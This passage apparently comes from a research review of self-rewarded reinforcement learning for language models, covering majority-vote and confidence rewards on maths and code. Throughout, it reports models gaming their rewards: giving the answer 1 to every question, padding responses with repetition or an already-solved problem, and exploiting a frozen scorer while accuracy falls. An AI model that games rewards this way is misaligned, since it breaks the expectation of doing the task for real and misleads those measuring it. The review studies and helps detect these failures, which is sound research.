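This behaviour earns the maximum reward. If every response to every question ends in 1, then 1 wins every vote and every response matches the pseudo-label. All the advantages are then zero, so the reward no longer changes the model. A stray response that ends in something else loses the vote and becomes less likely. As with a single question, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 is too weak to prevent this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues pointed out the same loophole in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, with 0 as the answer to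 every problem.

A model could also earn the maximum reward by settling on a separate answer to each question, and those answers could even be correct. But it would have to settle on an answer again for every new question, which is hard if it cannot solve the question reliably. Giving the same answer every time works even on questions the model has never seen. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that this is why a steady supply of new problems pushes the model towards a constant answer, and why this shift happened sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH-12K.

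In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 7,500 MATH problems, and it too ended up answering 1 to nearly everything. The training reward rose almost to its maximum as accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%. About 2.4% of the problems have 1 as their correct answer, so by then the model was right only on those.

They attribute the spread of one answer to shared parameters. In a simplified model of the final answer, each possible answer has an offset that is the same for all questions. If the answer 1 gets the most votes in a batch, training raises its offset, which makes 1 more likely on every question, including those where it used to be rare. It then gets more votes in the next batch. This would also help explain why the winner is a small whole number, since such answers are plausible guesses for many problems.

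The outputs looked quite different in the two collapses. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a model asked for the sum of the positions of a curve's two vertical asymptotes correctly finds –2/3 and –1, adds them to get –5/3, and then states that the answer is 1. The KL divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens but much more slowly on the reasoning, so the overall divergence stayed low. Ye and colleagues argue that the KL penalty encourages this because it applies to every token that changes, so the model can reach agreement with the smallest penalty by changing only the answer. Their penalty weight was 0.005, five times that of Shafayat and colleagues, which may partly explain why the reasoning stayed intact, though the models, data and learning rates also differed. An alarm based on average KL divergence would have caught the first collapse but could easily have missed the second.

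The exploit also occurs outside mathematics. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, but after 500 steps it collapsed towards a single output.

### Why token entropy can rise while the answer becomes certain

In the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues, the collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens, with very high policy entropy. One would expect low entropy after collapse, because sharpening reduces uncertainty.

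The two observations are compatible because policy entropy averages over all token positions, while the vote depends only on the final answer. Suppose a collapsed response has four near-random tokens with an entropy of 8 each, followed by four tokens that write out the boxed 1 with an entropy near zero. Policy entropy is then about 4, out of a maximum of 11.9 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. A coherent solution of 500 tokens might average 0.3, because grammar and algebra make most of its tokens predictable. Collapse can therefore raise policy entropy even when every response gives the same answer.

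Once the answer no longer depends on the earlier tokens, any text before it earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't keep that text sensible. During the transition, the reward probably also pushes the model somewhat towards nonsense. Working through the question tends to produce an answer specific to it, which loses the vote if most responses already end in 1, so responses that skip the working win more often.

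Policy entropy does not always rise, however. It fell when He and colleagues ran majority-vote training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and it fell faster than under ground-truth training. A rise or fall in entropy therefore does not reliably indicate whether a model is collapsing.

### The 2026 replication and its sweep of settings

He et al. trained a model on about 17,000 DAPO problems, with 64 questions per step, eight responses to each question and no KL penalty. At first the model matched or beat the ground-truth run on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The majority-vote reward then kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

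Part of this split follows from the definitions. For a question with a wrong pseudo-label, let *p* be the share of responses that give the pseudo-label and *c* the share that give the correct answer. The average vote reward is *p*, and reward accuracy is 1 – *p* – *c*, the share that give any other wrong answer. As responses converge on the pseudo-label, the other wrong answers disappear, so the vote reward rises and reward accuracy falls even if no more pseudo-labels become wrong. If 60% of the pseudo-labels were correct and stayed correct, reward accuracy would settle at 60% once all responses to each question agreed. If it falls well below the initial label accuracy, some correct pseudo-labels must have become wrong. The drop in test accuracy is more direct evidence of harm. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case with Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, in which agreement rose much faster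 than under ground-truth training but accuracy did not rise to match.

To check whether poor settings were to blame, He and colleagues varied four of them, one at a time. The table shows the results for the majority-vote reward.

| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature (higher means more varied responses) | 0.6 to 1.2 | Low values made label accuracy unstable; 1.2 stayed stable longer but peaked lower |
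| Questions per parameter update | 1 to 64 | Collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 |
| KL penalty weight | 0 or 0.005 | The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps |
| Responses per question | 4 to 32 | Collapse within 180 steps at 32 and within 220 at 16; stable for a full pass at 4 and 8 |

He and colleagues attribute the second result to stale rewards. With one question per update, the model changes 64 times before the next vote, so most updates use votes from an earlier version of the model. But 20 of these 64-update steps also add up to 1,280 updates, more than the most stable run went through before it collapsed. The number of updates may explain much of the difference.

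The last row is surprising because more votes should give more reliable pseudo-labels. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote also strengthens the signal for the majority answer, whether or not it is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports the opposite result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC problems, where going from 16 to 64 responses made accuracy more stable. Both results are possible because extra votes help only when the model's most common answer is right, so the net effect depends on the mix of questions.

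Finally, He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. The model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues describe eventual collapse as a fundamental limitation, inevitable once the model's confidence stops matching correctness. They are more cautious about the sweep itself, reporting that nearly all settings eventually degraded. The table compares their longest run with other runs that used an ordinary majority-vote reward. The number of steps per pass is the number of training questions divided by the number used in each step.

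| Researchers | Model | Training questions | Steps per pass | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 (DAPO) | 1,090 | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12,000 (MATH) | 750 | Collapse after more than two passes |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 919 (AIME) | 57 | Level with ground-truth training over ten passes |
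| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 17,398 (DAPO) | 1,090 | Collapse |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 12,000 (MATH) | 750 | Stable |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | about 17,000 (DAPO) | 270 | Collapse near 1,000 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 (science) | 16 | Collapse after 500 steps |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 7,500 (MATH) | 59 | Accuracy falls from 44.0% to 2.4% |
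| Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7,500 (MATH) | 59 | Accuracy rises from 76.3% to 79.8%, then ends at 75.1% after ten passes |

Long runs usually collapse, but some stay stable. The stable runs are weak evidence against He and colleagues because they may have been too short. Ten passes through the 919 AIME problems take only about 575 steps. In another comparison by He and colleagues, some Qwen models with extra training in mathematics or on worked solutions kept a moderate vote reward, between 0.3 and 0.6, for the whole run. We can't tell from these runs whether the models would have collapsed with more training. In theory, giving the same answer to every question is a stable end point, but so is settling on a separate answer to each question, so the theory shows that collapse can happen and last, but not that it must happen.

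None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, and the evidence on size is mixed. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In those by Ye and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter model lost less than five percentage points from its peak, whereas the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost almost all of its accuracy. The larger model still ended below its starting accuracy, and its last ten checkpoints averaged 75.2%, so the decline was lasting. These results are hard to extrapolate to much larger models.

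Small changes to the method prevented collapse for as long as researchers tested them. Shafayat and colleagues took the majority vote once, with the base model, and used those pseudo-labels throughout training. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with repeated votes. Because the labels are fixed, a model that answers 1 to every question earns a reward only where the label is 1. But some of the labels are wrong, and training still reinforces those errors.

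Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by the base model's accuracy or, without labels, by how often its responses agreed. Accuracy didn't fall over three passes, and it matched that of ground-truth training on the full set. The vote reward quickly settled around 0.9, which left little to gain from the shortcut. Qwen3-14B-Base was also stable on these problems. But three passes through a third of the data take no longer than one pass through all of it, and the researchers acknowledge that further training could still cause a collapse.

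Ye and colleagues made a more targeted change: they still rewarded agreement but excluded the answer tokens from the update, so training could change the answer only indirectly, by changing the reasoning. Their models stayed stable for ten passes, and the 14-billion-parameter model finished at 80.3% instead of 75.1%. Collapse returned when they removed the restriction. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of the usual update did no harm, but half slowly degraded accuracy, and three quarters made it collapse quickly. This is good evidence that directly reinforcing answer tokens causes the collapse in their setting.

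It therefore seems too strong to call collapse inevitable in majority-vote training generally. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that small and medium-sized models usually collapse when trained with the ordinary method on large, difficult training sets, and that tuning the standard settings mostly changes when they collapse. The eventual collapse also doesn't cancel the early gains. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that training without labels often recovers most of the improvement that training on correct answers would bring, although training on correct answers still finished ahead in the paper's own runs.

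### Stopping before the fall

Collapse matters less if researchers can stop training in time. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and used it to choose when to stop. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so the others were also close to their best at that point.

The method needs some correct answers, which self-rewarded training was meant to avoid. 170 labelled problems are few compared with 17,398, but they also have to resemble the problems that matter. All the tests in this experiment were in mathematics, so it is unclear whether a peak there would mark the right moment to stop training for another subject. With one response to each of 170 problems, the standard error can be almost four percentage points. A collapse towards zero would still be visible, but a slow decline like that of the 14-billion-parameter model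 would be hard to detect without more samples or more problems. Stopping early also only preserves the peak, which on DAPO was a quarter below what ground-truth training eventually achieved.

Some warning signs can be detected without labels. Ye and colleagues counted the distinct final answers in each batch of questions, and the number shrank towards one as their models collapsed. Different problems rarely all have the same answer, so this is a clear sign that something has gone wrong. However, the count would not detect a model that had settled on a different wrong answer to each question.

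## Long training runs with a confidence reward

A model trained with a confidence reward can score higher only by writing text that is more predictable to it. The reward does not depend on the final answer, so giving the same answer to every question has no particular advantage. In long runs, responses have shrunk to a fraction of their original length or become repetitive, and some models have padded their answers with easy material unrelated to the question.

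### How the formula shapes the failure

He and colleagues tested the three confidence rewards defined earlier and a fourth, the raw probability of the response. This is the product of the token probabilities, so it favours short responses. The other three rewards are averages over tokens. If a response of *n* tokens has an average score of *s*, and the model adds *m* tokens with an average score of *u*, the new average is

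$$\frac{ns+mu}{n+m},$$

which is higher than *s* whenever *u* is. Padding therefore raises an averaged reward if the model finds the padding more predictable than the rest of the response. Repeated text usually meets this condition, because after a few repetitions a language model gives the next one a probability close to 1.

The table applies both rules to three made-up responses. Ranking by the sum of the log-probabilities is the same as ranking by raw probability.

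| Response | Sum of log-probabilities | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens of working at –0.30 each | –90 | –0.30 |
| The same working, then 700 repeated tokens at –0.01 each | –97 | –0.10 |
| A bare answer of 10 tokens at –0.50 each | –5 | –0.50 |

The bare answer has the highest raw probability and the padded response has the highest average, so neither rule ranks the plain working first.

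He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with each of these four rewards and with a majority-vote reward, tuning the settings separately for each. The failures were consistent with how each reward is calculated. Training on raw probability made responses very short, while training on token-level entropy or length-normalised log-probability made the model repeat high-probability text. The runs with self-certainty and the majority vote declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

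Zhao and colleagues saw the same two biases. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the unnormalised log-probability, response length and accuracy both dropped sharply. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the length-normalised version, the model wrote overly long responses and training became unstable. The token-level entropy reward damaged Qwen2.5-1.5B even more, and the model ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. That model already repeated itself often before training, so it produced many repetitive samples for training to reinforce.

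An averaged reward can also make responses shorter, because deleting text that scores below the average raises the average. A model whose working contains a lot of hesitation can score higher by leaving the working out, while a model prone to loops can score higher by extending them. Whether responses get longer or shorter therefore depends on both the formula and what the model tends to write.

Self-certainty is also an average, so padding can raise it. He and colleagues attribute its slower decline to the comparison with a uniform distribution, which they consider less aggressive than raising probabilities directly. They did not test this explanation separately, and in other experiments self-certainty was sometimes the worst of the three averaged rewards.

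### Gains within 20 steps, then decline

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on the 7,500 MATH problems, with 128 problems per step, eight responses to each problem, and a KL penalty weight of 0.005. The 80 steps are about 1.4 passes through the data. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems that three of the models solved. "Collapsed" means the gradients became extremely large and responses suddenly became much shorter.

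| Model | Reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Log-probability | 52.4 | Collapsed | | | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Token-level entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | Collapsed | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Log-probability | 58.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
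| Qwen3-1.7B | Token-level entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Log-probability | 59.1 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Token-level entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the pattern this way: models improve until about step 20, then gradually decline. That fits the two smaller models trained with self-certainty, which both ended below their starting scores. With the other two rewards, the Qwen3 models peaked later, and with token-level entropy both were still well above their starting scores at step 80. Self-certainty lasted longest on Qwen2.5-3B but did worst on both Qwen3 models, so no reward was safest for every model.

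Zhao and colleagues got a better result with a similar method. Their Qwen2.5-3B, trained with self-certainty on the same problems, gained almost seven percentage points in 58 steps. In a run of two passes, it stayed near its peak, while the same model trained on token-level entropy declined steadily and wrote longer responses. They lowered the learning rate during training and used a prompt instructing the model to stop right after writing the boxed answer. Either choice might have delayed the decline, but they didn't test either one separately.

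### What the early gains consist of

The grading program accepts only answers in a box, so a response can contain the right answer and still get no credit. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH500 by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the right format. The scores match those of the self-certainty run.

| Step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format | All right answers |
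|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

The last column is the sum of the two columns of right answers. For step 40, Zhang and colleagues report 235 right answers and 261 wrong ones, and they describe a fall from 291 to 235. But their own counts add up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so the number of right answers fell from 291 to 261.

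In the first 20 steps, the number of responses that earned credit rose by 28, but the number of right answers fell by two. The whole gain on this test came from better formatting. By step 40, the model produced 30 fewer right answers than at the start, but its score was the same because better formatting offset the loss.

One of their examples shows how a reward that doesn't measure format can improve it. They asked Qwen3-1.7B for the remainder when a polynomial of degree ten is divided by *x*² – 1. Before training, the model found the correct remainder, –13*x* + 3, after about 2,800 tokens and checked it at two values of *x*. It then debated whether to write it as 3 – 13*x* until it reached the 3,072-token limit without giving a boxed answer. After 40 steps of training on token-level entropy, it solved the problem directly and boxed the result. Hesitant text scores low on confidence, so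 training shortens it, and more responses give a boxed answer before the token limit.

The length limit probably also explains why Qwen3-4B's scores on MATH500 and AIME 2025 diverged. When trained on token-level entropy, the model kept most of its gain on MATH500. On AIME 2025, where it could write up to 20,480 tokens, its accuracy rose from 50% to 62% by step 20, then fell to 31% by step 80. The AIME set is so small that each problem is worth about four percentage points, but a fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A model with such a high token limit gains less from being brief, and harder problems need more reasoning.

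Format also accounts for some of the largest gains elsewhere. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly wrote repetitive nonsense in response to Zhao and colleagues' chat-style prompts, and it scored 0.2% on GSM8K. After 58 training steps with self-certainty as the only reward, it scored 71.1%. It is unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic in so few steps without being given any correct answers.

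### Fewer words like "but" and "wait"

Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to the loss of what they call transitional words. They counted 14 of these, including "but", "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which a model uses to question a step or try another approach. These words tend to appear where the next token is uncertain, and the text can continue in many ways after them. Self-certainty and token-level entropy depend on the whole distribution at each position, not on which token the model draws. The model can therefore score higher by avoiding points where it might change course.

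In the self-certainty runs, the frequency of these words on MATH500 fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in 80 steps for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.007 to 0.003 for Qwen2.5-3B. In the polynomial example, after 80 steps of training on token-level entropy, Qwen3-1.7B simplified the polynomial correctly but added the *x* terms to get –5*x* instead of –13*x*. It boxed the wrong remainder without checking it, although the untrained model had made the check that would have exposed the error.

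They propose that training helps at first by removing needless doubt, then hurts by removing useful doubt. This is plausible, but the word counts are weak evidence for it. For Qwen2.5-3B, most of the decline in these words came in the first 20 steps, while its score was rising. For Qwen3-4B, the frequency was the same at steps 20 and 80, but its score fell five points between them. Zhang and colleagues also point to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which kept improving under self-certainty, and suggest that a model with more mathematical knowledge can manage with less deliberation, but they give no word counts for that model. A direct test would be to keep these words in place during training and check whether accuracy still falls.

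They also offer a theoretical reason why confidence rewards reduce entropy. Treat each whole response as a single choice with its own adjustable score. If an update changes each score by η times the advantage, the entropy of the distribution over responses changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),\,A(y)\big).$$

Entropy falls when more probable responses tend to have higher advantages. If the reward is the length-normalised log-probability, this is always true when all responses have the same length. When their lengths differ, a less probable response can earn a higher reward, and the update then favours it.

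The proof for self-certainty has a different gap. It assumes that training directly raises the self-certainty of the distribution, but in the actual runs self-certainty only determines which sampled responses to reinforce. When Zhao and colleagues optimised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed, while ordinary reinforcement learning with self-certainty as the reward remained stable. Still, policy entropy fell steadily under all three rewards in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

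### Training on programming problems

Confidence rewards are especially attractive for programming because two correct programs can look completely different, so voting on answers is hard, and good test cases take a lot of work to write. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason at length from the outputs of a much larger one. They used 6,753 programming problems, 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. Besides the three averaged rewards, they tested probability disparity, the average gap in probability between the two most likely tokens.

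The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of 279 programming problems. A comparison run with a reward for passing test cases reached 15.4% at step 100.

| Reward | Best score | Last reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Log-probability | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |

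With four responses per problem, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of up to about one percentage point. Token-level entropy's early lead over the comparison run could therefore be noise, but the drop under self-certainty is much too large to be noise.

Between steps 10 and 100, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 under all four confidence rewards, while those in the comparison run averaged about 5,300 at the end. The density of words associated with reasoning fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3, compared with 11.4 in the comparison run. Repetition increased at least 17-fold, from a very low level.

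The appendix describes other runs with the same settings and peak scores that ended with long responses rather than short ones. At steps 150 to 170, the runs rewarded with token-level entropy, log-probability and probability disparity produced responses of around 8,000 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192, with entropy near zero. The simplest explanation is that responses first became short and later filled up with repetition, though Jin and colleagues do not describe such a reversal. With eight or 12 responses per problem, the same rewards ended in short responses. This supports the view that an averaged reward does not by itself determine the direction of a length collapse.

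Jin and colleagues also trained with random rewards, which carry no information about the responses. With a longer limit of 16,000 tokens, the randomly rewarded model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 14.5% for the best of the four confidence rewards and 18.5% for the reward for passing tests. For this model, rewarding confidence was no better than rewarding at random. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, was an exception. It reached 41.5% with self-certainty, compared with 34.6% for training on test cases, and kept this lead until the run ended at step 105. The two methods were level on the newer problems in LiveCodeBench v6. Jin and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which is too strong given Qwen3-4B's lead, although entropy fell towards zero in that model as well.

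Changing the training settings helped only a little. A KL penalty slowed the collapse under self-certainty but did not prevent it. Jin and colleagues recommend sampling at a high temperature, but their runs at 1.2 ended with lower accuracy than those at 0.8 for all four rewards. He and colleagues found that a temperature of 1.2 considerably delayed collapse for every confidence reward except self-certainty, so the best temperature may depend on the model or the task.

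### Confidence training as a warm-up

If the gains come early, starting with a confidence reward and switching to correct answers before the decline might reduce how much of the training needs correct answers. Jin and colleagues took models from various points in the confidence runs and trained them on test cases for 40 more steps. The model switched after 50 steps of self-certainty reached 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from training on test cases throughout. Those switched after 80 and 105 steps reached 12.5% and 12.0%.

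The warm-up therefore did not significantly improve final accuracy. It may have saved some training on test cases, but confirming this would require knowing how a fresh model scores after 40 steps. Switching late was also not always harmful. The model recovered to 14.8% when the switch came after 105 steps of token-level entropy, compared with 15.1% when it came after 50.

In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues got slightly better results from one pass with self-certainty followed by one pass with correct answers than from two passes with correct answers. The scores were 67.2% and 64.4% on MATH500, and 83.8% and 83.4% on GSM8K. The MATH500 difference is 14 problems and the GSM8K scores are almost equal, so this is modest evidence that the self-certainty warm-up helped.

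### Padding answers with easy text

In most of these experiments, the model in training also computes the confidence scores, so the scorer changes at every step. Zhao and colleagues compared this with using the original base model as a fixed scorer. Around the 100th update, the model trained with the fixed scorer learned to add a second, already solved problem after its answer. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. The run with the changing scorer remained stable.

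The trick works because the reward is an average over the whole response, and the easily predicted text of a solved problem raises that average. A fixed scorer probably makes the trick more attractive, because it always gives the same text the same score, so the model can improve its reward only by writing something else. With a changing scorer, the model also becomes more confident in its ordinary working, so it gains less from padding.

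Zhao and colleagues' own results with a larger model count against their general conclusion that a changing scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B already tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training with the changing scorer made this worse. They stopped it by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem, but they made these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered. They also report that incomplete or confusing questions can lead a model to write problem-like text, with growing confidence, instead of answering. This usually reduced accuracy only slightly, and the models recovered on cleaner data.

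### Comparison with majority-vote runs

Training with a confidence reward, like training with a majority vote, often begins with a real gain in test scores, and the reward can keep rising after accuracy has started to fall. The standard settings also affect both kinds of training similarly. He and colleagues found that making many updates on the same batch of responses sped up collapse with the majority vote and with most confidence rewards, though self-certainty was unusually robust.

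When all of the model's answers to a question agree, a majority vote gives every response the same reward, so the advantages are zero and the question stops affecting the model. Confidence scores, however, are almost never exactly equal. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, a group with rewards between –0.0101 and –0.0100 can produce updates as large as one with rewards between –0.5 and –0.1. Training can therefore keep changing the text long after the answer has settled, which may be why these runs end in extreme brevity or repetition.

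The symptoms also differ. In majority-vote runs, policy entropy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and one collapsed model still wrote sensible reasoning before a wrong final answer. With confidence rewards, entropy consistently fell because the reward more or less measures low entropy, so falling entropy alone is not a warning sign. A sudden change in response length or repetition is a warning sign, and researchers can detect it without an answer key.

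Freezing the source of the reward also had opposite effects. Training became stable when Shafayat and colleagues computed majority-vote pseudo-labels once and kept them, but when Zhao and colleagues froze the confidence scorer, the model learned to exploit it. A frozen pseudo-label rewards only one answer per question, whereas a frozen scorer assigns a score to any text, including text that does not address the question.

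## Tracking individual questions: how wrong answers become fixed

An average score doesn't show which answers changed. If training raises the number of right answers on a 100-question test from 50 to 60, it may have corrected ten answers and made none wrong, or corrected 30 and made 20 wrong. Several groups have therefore tracked individual questions. They agree that self-rewarded training rarely replaces a wrong answer the model already favours, but they report very different rates of right answers becoming wrong.

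### Training on 25 questions, one at a time

He and colleagues picked 25 MATH500 problems at random and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately, for 100 passes with eight responses each. The reward was the length-normalised log-probability, so the experiment tests a confidence reward, not a majority vote. Throughout training, they checked whether the model's greedy response and its highest-reward sampled response were each correct.

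The greedy answer switched from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not it was correct. With so few problems, the true rate of switching could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 31%.

Even the three switches look like sharpening. The greedy response doesn't always have the highest average log-probability. On the two problems that improved, the highest-reward sample was usually right while the greedy response was still wrong, and training moved the model towards that sample. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward sample kept alternating between right and wrong. However, He and colleagues observed these samples during training, so the samples explain the switches after the fact but do not show that anyone could have predicted them.

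In a second experiment, He and colleagues tested whether the effects spread to other problems. They chose six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and again trained the model on each one separately. In all six runs, the model's greedy answers to two problems not used in the training changed from wrong to right. Reinforcing a mistake on one question can therefore improve the answer to another.

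This result is limited because the two test problems were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them alone. The model's highest-scoring responses to them already tended to be right, so any training that made it favor those responses more strongly might have had the same effect. Ruling that out would require a comparison with random rewards.

### Six possible outcomes for a question

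*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed far more questions, this time with a majority-vote reward. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B directly on test sets without the answers, using 64 responses per vote. Across the three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 44.5% of questions were right throughout, 21.6% degraded and 0.7% were newly learned. They conclude that degraded questions outnumber learned ones by 31 to one and that the gains in average accuracy are "largely an illusion of learning".

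Those figures depend on how they define the classes. For each question, they measure the right answer's answer share, averaging over the first three checkpoints for the initial share and the last five for the final share.

| Class | Initial share of the right answer | Final share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | At least 0.7 | At least 0.6 |
| Degraded | At least 0.5 | More than 0.2 below the initial share |
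| Learned | Below 0.15 | At least 0.5 |
| Marginal degraded | From 0.15 to just under 0.7 | More than 0.15 below the initial share |
| Marginal stable | From 0.15 to just under 0.7 | At most 0.15 below the initial share, or higher |
| Always wrong | Below 0.15 | Below 0.5 |

The classes overlap, although Lin and colleagues describe them as mutually exclusive. For example, a question that falls from 0.9 to 0.65 is both "stable always right" and "degraded". Some questions also fit no class, such as one that falls from 0.75 to 0.58.

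The bigger problem is that "learned" is the only class for improvements, and it requires the right answer to be nearly absent at the start. A question whose right answer rises from 0.2 to 1.0 counts as "marginal stable", and one whose right answer rises from 0.14 to 0.49 counts as "always wrong". A fall of just over 0.2 can make a question "degraded", while "learned" requires a rise of more than 0.35. The ratio of 31 to one therefore compares a broad class of losses with a narrow class of gains. The scheme also misses some losses, since a question whose right answer falls from 0.15 to zero is "marginal stable" too.

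### The classes do not fit the accuracy scores

The table sets the two classes beside the accuracy that Lin and colleagues report for the same training on MATH-500. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2 | 81.0 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9 | 89.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

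Qwen3-4B gained 36 points on MATH-500 and between 31 and 52 points on the three other test sets. Only 0.4% of its MATH-500 questions count as learned, so nearly all of the gain there must lie in the two "stable" classes or have happened before the third checkpoint. Some of the gain may come from finishing within the 3,072-token response limit rather than from better mathematics, since that limit has cut off the long reasoning of other Qwen3 models before they boxed an answer.

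The Llama figures are harder to explain. Lin and colleagues also report how much the right answer's share changed in each class. On average it fell by 0.63 for degraded questions and by 0.31 for marginally degraded ones, which made up another 6.4%. It hardly moved in the other classes, apart from the single learned question. Weighting these changes by the size of each class gives

$$0.538\times(-0.63)+0.064\times(-0.31)+0.002\times 0.76+\dots\approx -0.36.$$

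The average share of right answers should therefore have fallen by 36 percentage points, but pass@1 rose by eight. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same calculation gives a fall of nine points, but the reported pass@1 rose by almost four.

The choice of baseline could account for part of this. If accuracy on a question jumps before the third checkpoint and later slips back, the question can count as degraded even though it ends no worse than in the untrained model. But the baseline doesn't explain Llama's reported final accuracy of 52.1%. Even if accuracy on every question ended as high as the question's class and average change allow, Llama's final accuracy would be at most about 31%.

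An appendix calls the measure pseudo-label accuracy, which might mean how often the majority vote was right. That reading does little to reconcile the two sets of figures either, because a model that has settled on wrong majority answers should also be wrong in most single responses. The two sets may come from different grading rules or sampling settings, but they can't both describe the same responses.

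The mismatch matters for the overall result because MATH-500 supplies 1,500 of the 1,590 model-question pairs behind the 21.6%. Llama's 269 degraded questions on MATH-500 make up nearly four fifths of all degraded pairs. Until someone explains the mismatch, 21.6% is not a reliable estimate of the share of questions that training damages.

A question can then count as "degraded" just because the right answer's recorded share fell noticeably from a level that training may already have raised. The model need not have ended up worse on it than before training, and the majority answer need not have changed from right to wrong. A question counts as "learned" if the right answer was nearly absent and became common. That is a reasonable definition of a new ability, but it leaves out other useful improvements, such as a model going from being right one time in five to always being right. Models probably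 did get worse on some questions, particularly the weakest model, but the classes don't show how many.

### The early period when a right answer can still win

To explain how a right answer disappears, Lin and colleagues rely less on those classes than on the flip rate, which is how often a question's majority answer changes from one vote to the next. Computing it doesn't require an answer key. Suppose six successive votes on the earlier counting question give the majority answers 41, 33, 41, 41, 33 and 33. The majority answer changes in three of the five transitions, so the flip rate is 0.6.

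The flip rate tends to rise early in training, while two or more answers are common, and then drops as one of them becomes dominant. Lin and colleagues call the early period in which the right answer can still prevail the "correct-answer extinction window". On MATH-500 it lasted for about the first third of training, and on the AIME sets it ended sooner. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate had collapsed. They report that degraded questions rarely recovered, which fits the lock-in seen in the single-letter experiments.

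Part of this pattern follows from how the questions were selected. One graph includes only questions that ended as "degraded" or "always wrong", so its curve has to finish low. On these questions, the right answer at first won about 58% of Llama's votes on MATH-500, and by the final third of training it won almost none. The timing of this drop is informative because the selection only guarantees a low finish, and the right answers disappeared well before the end of training.

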